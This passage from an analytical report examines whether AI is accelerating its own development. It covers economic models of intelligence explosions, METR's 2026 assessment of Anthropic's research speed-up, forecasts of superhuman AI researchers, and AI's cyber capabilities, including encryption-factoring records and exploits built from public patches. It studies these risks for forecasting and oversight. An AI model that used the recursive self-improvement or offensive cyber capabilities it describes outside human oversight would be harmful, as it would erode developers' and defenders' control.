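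Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. The efficiency condition alone failed in 37 percent, the capability condition alone in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent.

Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover conflicting evidence. The most important disagreement is over how fast efficiency grows, with four estimates ranging from 1.09-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Used alone, the lowest estimate would put efficiency returns at about 0.1, and the highest would put them at 1.36. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest.

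The capability result is also less secure than the figure of 3.45 suggests. The estimate of how much work long tasks account for relies on only 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. Taken literally, the fitted curve implies that an AI with a 16-hour time horizon can do almost 90% of AI research, measured in working hours. Tadepalli uses only the rate at which the human share shrinks, not its level, but a year-long research project is still far outside the data.

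Cunningham and colleagues asked more directly whether each improvement in AI already speeds up research enough to produce the next. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, a model needs about 15 percent more effective compute in training to gain one point, and 15 percent more research effort makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. This feedback loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

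Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI had made the company's researchers four times as productive over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate, productivity would have risen only about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That suggests the loop was not yet self-sustaining. But 9 percent is an average, and the gain per point could have been rising. Gains of 3 percent for each of the first eight points and 15.5 percent for each of the last eight would also multiply to about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

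This is compatible with Tadepalli's results, because a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks, which is the process Tadepalli models.

### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model has a large gap because it includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need to test their ideas. If a laboratory suddenly has a million AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments, most of them may have to wait to run theirs.

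*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how easily staff and computing power can replace each other, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024. If one can easily replace the other, companies should buy much more computing power per researcher when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. If companies need them in fixed proportions, a change in prices should have little effect on that ratio.

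In their basic model, the substitution parameter between researchers and computing power was 2.58, meaning that companies used about 28 percent more computing power per researcher when wages rose 10 percent relative to the price of computing. Any value above 1 means that extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, so an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough.

When they then accounted for the growing size of the leading models, since an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a big one, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible,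 because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

The two answers differ because computing became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of computing halves but a leading model needs eight times as much of it. A full-scale experiment then costs four times as much. If companies spend a growing share of their money on computing, they could be taking advantage of cheap chips, or they could have no choice but to pay for expensive experiments.

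The data are too limited to show which interpretation is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, leaving 10 percent for final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor wouldn't affect the results, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

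If better experimental design lets a laboratory learn what it needs from models a thousandth of the size, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many experiments. But after a one-off gain like that, the number of experiments it could run would still limit research. To escape that limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

In Tadepalli's baseline, counting even a modest allowance for experimental computing power as a research input raises the growth rate of inputs from 0.86 to 1.15. Efficiency returns then fall from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for an explosion.

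Computing power for training could be another limit, because some new methods only help in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is AI's capability, A the quality of its algorithms and T the computing power used in training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers could then discover excellent methods that nobody had enough chips to use. For the same reason, the lowest of the four efficiency estimates excludes improvements that depend on scale.

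Partial automation can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows down. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that one to $5 million reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Cutting it to zero would save only another $5 million, so progress would slow unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

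More capable AI can also earn money to buy more chips, which would relax some of these limits. This feedback loop is slower, and models of the whole economy, such as Davidson's, cover it.

### How fast the loop can turn

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion means that A reaches infinity on a particular date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Few people, if any, expect this to happen literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can keep accelerating without heading towards such a date, although the equations make this look impossible.

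Part of the reason is that economists use equations in which the speed of progress depends on a power of A. If progress instead follows dA/dt = A × log(A), A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord suggests this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers grew. He admits the range of equations with this property is narrow.

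The more important reason is that the loop runs in discrete steps. Someone has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. Suppose each cycle takes six months and increases A by its own square. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after two years. Despite this rapid growth, A cannot become infinite, because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period.

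An infinite value of A requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. Ord takes an example from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. If the first cycle takes two years and each later cycle takes half as long as the previous one, all of them finish within four years. Adding only 1 to A in each cycle is then enough to make it infinite.

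The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If each cycle takes 12 months divided by its number in the sequence (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), 100 cycles take about five years and 1,000 take seven and a half. The total time has no upper limit, so there is no asymptote, however much AI improves in each cycle. Ord's general result is that A reaches infinity on a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit.

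Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can revise the software around a model in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months to develop, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains probably run out early.

He therefore expects an explosion to go through phases. Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months and improves AI by 10 percent, and each later cycle brings another 10 percent improvement in 10 percent less time than the one before. If no cycle can take less than a month, growth accelerates for about nine years and then settles at a steady rate, with AI becoming about three times as good every year. Eventually AI approaches some ceiling and levels off.

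Slower acceleration could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

Ord's argument also limits what the estimates by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues can show. Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the whole future path of the loop, so returns measured over a few years can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Ord still counts these measurements as evidence, and suggests that AI companies should also have to report their generation times.

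### Whether AI research is a narrow skill

All of this can happen before AI reaches human-level general intelligence only if AI below that level can do much of AI research, and people disagree about whether it can.

One reason to treat AI research as a narrow skill is that much of the work is easy to check. Developers can measure whether a program runs faster, or whether a new training method reaches a target score with less computing power. They can therefore train AI on these tasks by rewarding success, without a person grading the answers. Mathematics has the same advantage, and AI has solved famous mathematical problems while still making childish mistakes about pictures. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms includes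 only the narrow capabilities, and they think such an acceleration is more likely in the near term than one in broad capabilities.

The engineer Eric Drexler made a related argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". Drexler pictured many specialised systems that each do a limited job, such as proposing a design, writing code or running tests, instead of one machine that redesigns itself. Together they could automate AI development, although none would need long-term goals or the ability to act freely in the world. An outsider would see an industry improving very quickly.

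Drexler gives a reason to think that AI could automate research without any single system behaving like an independent agent. His argument is weaker on breadth, because the services together would still have to cover all the skills that research requires, and there may be a lot of them.

The opposing view is that automating AI research already requires something close to general intelligence, so the traditional starting point for takeoff would not be far wrong. A good researcher has to decide which of a hundred ideas is worth a month's work, guess whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one, and notice when a project has gone wrong. The work also draws on mathematics, statistics, software engineering, hardware and whatever subjects the model is supposed to learn. Tadepalli mentions that two researchers at Anthropic sorted the company's model research and development into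 378 categories of task. An AI that could do all of this work might have few important weaknesses left.

Judgement is also hard to train. If it takes six months of work to find out whether a research direction was good, an AI gets very few chances to learn from the outcome. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where a computer can't check them. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think AI agents might improve algorithms on benchmarks but remain worse at major breakthroughs, such as getting models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings.

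The evidence on how well AI does research is mixed. In one study, experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, which counts against the view that only people have good research judgement. Another study of autonomous research attempts found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Recent models have generally beaten people at optimisation problems, even when the people had between 8 and 40 hours, but have done badly at complex debugging. It is usually easy to check whether a bug is gone, so AI won't necessarily be good at a task just because the result can be checked.

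Tadepalli's cap shows how much depends on this dispute. Suppose that judgement makes up a tenth of AI research and that only people can supply it. The maximum speed-up in research effort is then tenfold if σ is 0 and about 370-fold if σ is 0.61. A shortage of chips for experiments could keep the actual speed-up far below these limits. But the limits are high enough that the need for human judgement is not, by itself, a reason to expect only a small speed-up before AI reaches human level. It is a much better reason to doubt that the acceleration would continue indefinitely, because that requires AI to keep taking over the tasks that people still do.

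A loop that runs on narrow skills might also produce AI that is still narrow. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not make AI better than people at work whose results have no clear score. Software could become vastly more efficient while AI remained poor at running a business or bringing up a child.

Narrow research systems could also lead to human-level general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is optimizing only for benchmark scores but discovers a way for models to learn from very little data and keep learning while in use. Those are among the abilities that the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 most obviously lacked. If narrow systems found them, human-level general intelligence would arrive during an acceleration that had already begun.

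## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, because nearly all the evidence came from what AI companies chose to publish. That autumn, Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause.

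### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's news article *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR did not try the company's unreleased models and did not ask to, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

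The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made 13 months of progress in 12, which hardly anyone would notice, while 2.9 would mean it made almost three years' worth.

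The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would suggest that 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may be a poor estimate for Anthropic.

METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with this judgement, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

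METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had contributed a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about the cause. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

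All of this concerns well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. A model can improve quickly at such tasks without getting much better at deciding what to research.

Readers can't check the most important parts of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers accelerate. METR was able to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities was also planned, but Anthropic dropped it before METR reached any conclusion.

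METR was independent of Anthropic, but not completely. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the assessment appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the company's chief executive had called for slower progress while METR was working on it. It is hard to say whether those pressures would raise or lower the number.

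### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

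Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97. Describing that figure as "less than two" is accurate but less informative than "roughly two".

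In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

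The policy's wording leaves some room for doubt. METR compared recent progress with an average over nineteen months, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate in the past. Suppose AECI rose by an average of 15 points a year in the earlier period, with a best stretch of 18 points a year, and now rises by 29. That is 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the best stretch. METR listed an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate might be too high. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, which benchmarks of well-specified tasks only partly cover.

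A threshold based on the pace of progress can reveal an acceleration long before AI automates the whole research process. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticized the company's argument for overlooking the possibility of acceleration without full automation. Anthropic had considered whether its models could automate research in some field, but a model that can't do so may still speed research up a great deal.

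### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates a labour uplift of roughly ten, meaning that Anthropic's researchers would have to work ten times as fast without AI to match their current output. The calculation has three steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

The first step assumes that a model's capability depends on its effective training compute, which is the computing power used multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Computing power has not been growing faster than before, so software has to supply all the extra progress. If software used to account for half of progress, it now has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If it used to account for two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a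 range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

The second step assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and combine according to a standard economic formula:

Software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays on its earlier trend, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

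The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips made up for this. At the new pace, Anthropic uses up the easier ideas faster, but the number of human researchers still grows at roughly its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to hold the pace steady. Cotra guesses that the required uplift is about ten after several months of faster progress, but describes the figure as very uncertain.

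The first two steps are easy to repeat with METR's other estimates. The table assumes that software used to account for half of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress compared with the earlier rate | Software progress compared with the earlier rate | Labour uplift needed, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternatives) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
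| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's alternatives) | 4.8 | 23 |

Squaring magnifies every error in the original estimate, so the published data are compatible with an uplift anywhere between slight and enormous.

The result depends just as much on the formula in the second step. If labour counted for two-thirds of research output instead of half, a tripling would require only 5.2 times as much labour. If it counted for one-third, it would require 27 times as much. The formula also assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. It uses a substitution parameter of 1, between Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of 2.58 and roughly zero. At zero, extra labour would have been useless without extra chips, so Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the doubling as evidence against the strictest view of computing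 bottlenecks. That inference depends on METR's judgement that AI labour caused the acceleration.

A tenfold uplift would also speed up research more than having ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten people can't do in one hour what one person does in ten hours, because they have to divide the work and explain it to one another. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

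### What researchers say and what experiments show

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The match would be more impressive if the calculation had ruled out more numbers, since an average answer of 4 or 20 would also have fitted somewhere in the table.

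People may also be reporting how much more work they do rather than how much more valuable it is. A researcher who used to run two experiments a week and now runs 24 could fairly report a twelvefold speed-up. But if the original two were the most promising, the 24 together produce less than twelve times as much knowledge. Labour uplift should measure the value of the work, which nobody knows until later.

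METR had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to infer the uplift from code output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. But AI may write longer code than people do, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

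A controlled experiment would be better evidence, but the best-known one gave the opposite result. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 percent slower in the first half of 2025. It began a second experiment with newer tools that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. We therefore have no trustworthy controlled measurement to compare with the Slack polls.

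Anthropic's automation figures are another possible check. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that Claude "led" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that still need humans limit the benefit of AI labour. A tenfold rise in research effort requires AI to be able to do at least 59 percent of the tasks with Tadepalli's preferred substitution parameter, or at least 32 percent with the most generous value. AI can help a great deal with work it does not lead, so a tenfold uplift is still possible, but much of the benefit would have to come from that help.

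### How the estimate changed one group's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly becomes superintelligent. Its forecasts use three milestones, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines as follows:

- An **Automated Coder** can do all of an AI project's coding and replace its entire coding staff.
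- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** can do all of the research and development, which makes the human researchers obsolete. Besides coding, it needs *research taste*, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments, at the level of the best human researcher.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

Only the last of these requires general ability, and it is a stricter standard than most definitions of human-level AI. In the group's model, the feedback loop can be well under way before AI meets that standard.

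In December 2025, the group's forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than its previous model's, in large part because the new model included a smaller AI speedup to research before that point. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a median of mid-2032.

METR's estimate contradicted that assumption. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate the estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI gives about the same figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an effect that large by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. The forecasters looked for what their model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

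In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the update's other forecasters, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, all of the update's forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste as a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027. Extending the staff's reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028. They also ran their existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration. The median date from those runs was February 2027.

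These results agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they rely heavily on data from one company over one year. The last method also has a problem when the model gives an outcome a very low probability, because the few runs that produce that outcome have unusual inputs, which then determine the forecast. When the group also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted dates became later. If the true effect of AI is nearer 1.3 than 1.7, the filter has kept the wrong runs.

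Not everyone was surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, in its Claude Opus 5.5 documentation. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has studied the question closely, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### The sceptics' case

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published in September before METR's findings, makes the most detailed sceptical argument. Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about progress, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects extremely fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

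He argues that AI is already superhuman in some narrow fields, but that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, so high scores lead to much smaller gains in practice. Developers also need exponentially more resources to keep progress steady, because each advance is harder to find than the last. They may therefore need better AI just to maintain the pace. When he wrote, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

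METR's findings weaken that last observation, although a doubling is still far from a runaway process. They weaken the argument about maintaining the pace much less. That argument and Cotra's third step both rely on the fact that AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra expects the uplift to keep growing fast enough to push the pace higher still, but Naam does not.

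Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining loop, a 15 percent gain in research productivity per index point, allows a rough comparison of the two positions. If Cotra's tenfold uplift built up over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, labour became 15.5 percent more productive per point, which looks like just enough. But if experiments matter as much as labour, research as a whole became only 7.5 percent more productive per point, about half of what the loop needs. Anthropic's newest internal models score higher than Opus 4.8, so the uplift may have taken more points. If it took 30, the loop would have about a quarter of the necessary strength, which is stronger than Naam's estimate but still too weak. Like Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate, though, these figures are averages that could hide a recent rise.

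In reply to the claim that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness in research, Patel expects skill at well-specified problems to be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Much of the value of mathematics lies in new concepts and theories, which a machine that only settles conjectures doesn't supply. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they don't need a theory of why. This is a good argument that METR's restriction to well-specified problems matters less than it seems, but it does not show that AI can tell which recipes are worth an expensive test.

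Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. Better AI clearly produces more research labour than he had thought. But extra labour has only been shown to help up to the present level, and a shortage of chips for experiments could start to matter later. He also thinks progress accelerated recently in part because it became easier, as when developers found that reinforcement learning worked well. Even if the acceleration never becomes self-sustaining, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

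In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 work by Barnett and Erdil, which argues that computing bottlenecks could dampen the acceleration of AI research. They still think at least some speed-up is plausible.

### Measurements that would separate the two sides

Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen measures of research automation and its effects in March 2026. Some of them would bear directly on this dispute.

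The most useful measure may be the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra's calculation implies that software is improving two to three times as fast as before. If the computing power needed used to fall to a third of its previous level each year, then at 2.5 times that pace it would fall to about a sixteenth. A much smaller fall would suggest that something other than better software had raised the AECI scores. The comparison would need new tests, because developers may have tuned their models to the old ones.

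Experiments that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks could measure labour uplift much more directly, and should be able to tell a twofold uplift from a twelvefold one. But they would be expensive, and METR's trouble with recruitment would get worse as fewer researchers agreed to work without AI.

Records of how researchers spend their time would help test the bottleneck argument. If AI does most of the coding but researchers spend the saved hours waiting for experiments, more AI labour will not help much. Figures on how a company divides its computing power would also help, since chips running AI systems doing research can't be used at the same time to test those systems' ideas.

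Headcount data would help test whether hiring explains much of the acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and guesses that the number of capability researchers has been growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year. But hiring at a constant rate was already part of the old trend, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if the company started hiring faster or hired unusually good people.

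Staff surveys and benchmarks are among the easiest measures to collect, but the two sides already interpret them differently. Benchmarks are also becoming less informative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

METR saw several of these figures at Anthropic but could not publish most of the details. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report commercially sensitive measures to governments in confidence, perhaps to be published as industry-wide totals. Officials could then compare companies without revealing to rivals how any of them had become faster.

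### A jump or a change of slope

By AI Impacts' method, a doubled rate of progress is not a discontinuity. After a year at 1.9 times the old pace, AECI is 0.9 years ahead of its trend, so Anthropic would have to keep up that pace for eleven years to get ten years ahead. In dprkay's version of METR's chart, scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. A sudden jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier pace would have put a new model about 150 points above the trend.

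The acceleration may still include a smaller jump. Claude Mythos Preview, from a new and more capable model family than Opus, was much better than its predecessors. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, could explain the scores of the public models alone. But unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly after Mythos, which is evidence against that explanation. dprkay finds that the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

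It takes time to tell a one-off jump from a steeper trend. Suppose the best score is 130 and has been rising 15 points a year. After a one-off jump of 10 points, it would reach 155 in one year and 185 in three. If the slope instead rose to 29 points a year with no jump, it would reach 159 in one year and 217 in three. Noise in the data could easily hide the four-point difference after one year, but not the 32-point difference after three.

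Release timing can also make the rate of progress appear to change when it hasn't. If a company starts releasing models more often, its best available model improves more often even if its research has not sped up. Epoch AI therefore prepares its data in four ways when it tests for acceleration. One way is to draw a straight line between successive record-setting models, so that more frequent releases alone don't look like faster progress.

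The apparent size of the change also depends on the scale. If each AECI point takes 15 percent more effective compute in training, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a gain of 15 points a year means effective compute grows eightfold each year, and 29 points means it grows 58-fold. The past year would look like a sudden leap on a linear graph of effective compute, while the same data appear as a steeper line on AECI.

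The published evidence best fits a change in the rate of progress, possibly with a modest jump at Mythos. A search for ten-year jumps would have missed this change. Anthropic's threshold could detect it because the threshold is based on the rate of progress, and applying it does not require deciding whether Claude has reached human level.

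## Cyber and biological capabilities as test cases

AI could matter enormously in AI research before it reaches human level. The same is true of hacking and biological weapons, where AI could help people do great harm while remaining poor at much else. By late 2026, AI had changed computer security a great deal, but the largest public experiment on laboratory work had found that AI had little effect.

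### What makes a narrow skill consequential

AlphaGo transformed the game of Go but had little effect outside it. A narrow skill is more likely to have large effects if it is easy to copy, if people can check the results quickly, if it involves few physical steps, and if defences against it adapt slowly.

A company can run thousands of copies of a model that finds software flaws, whereas training a thousand more human experts would take years. Competitors also catch up quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry gives a similar estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

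Fast checking makes even an unreliable system useful. An AI that succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. That many attempts is practical if a computer can recognise a success at once, but if each attempt takes a week in a laboratory, 300 in a row take nearly six years. Better software does not make cells grow faster, and physical work also requires equipment, materials and manual skill.

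Software defences adapt slowly because someone has to write a fix and then get it to every user. Security researchers call the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it the *patch gap*. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), an open-weight model cheaply and reliably worked out attacks on Firefox from published fixes that had not yet reached users.

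Two records for breaking encryption met most of these conditions. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number, but anyone can check an answer by multiplying. The record for the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that engineers using AI coding agents broke it twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude.

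The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, so the advance came from engineering rather than new mathematics. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. That threatens old systems, but the records did little immediate harm because defenders had switched years earlier to longer keys. Most current systems use keys of at least 2,048 bits, which are far harder to break.

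### Whether cyber ability jumped in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. AISI and Epoch AI have compared the model with earlier trends.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI measures models' time horizons on security tasks, using an 80 percent success rate instead of METR's 50 percent. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

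The tests were too easy to show how big the break was. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

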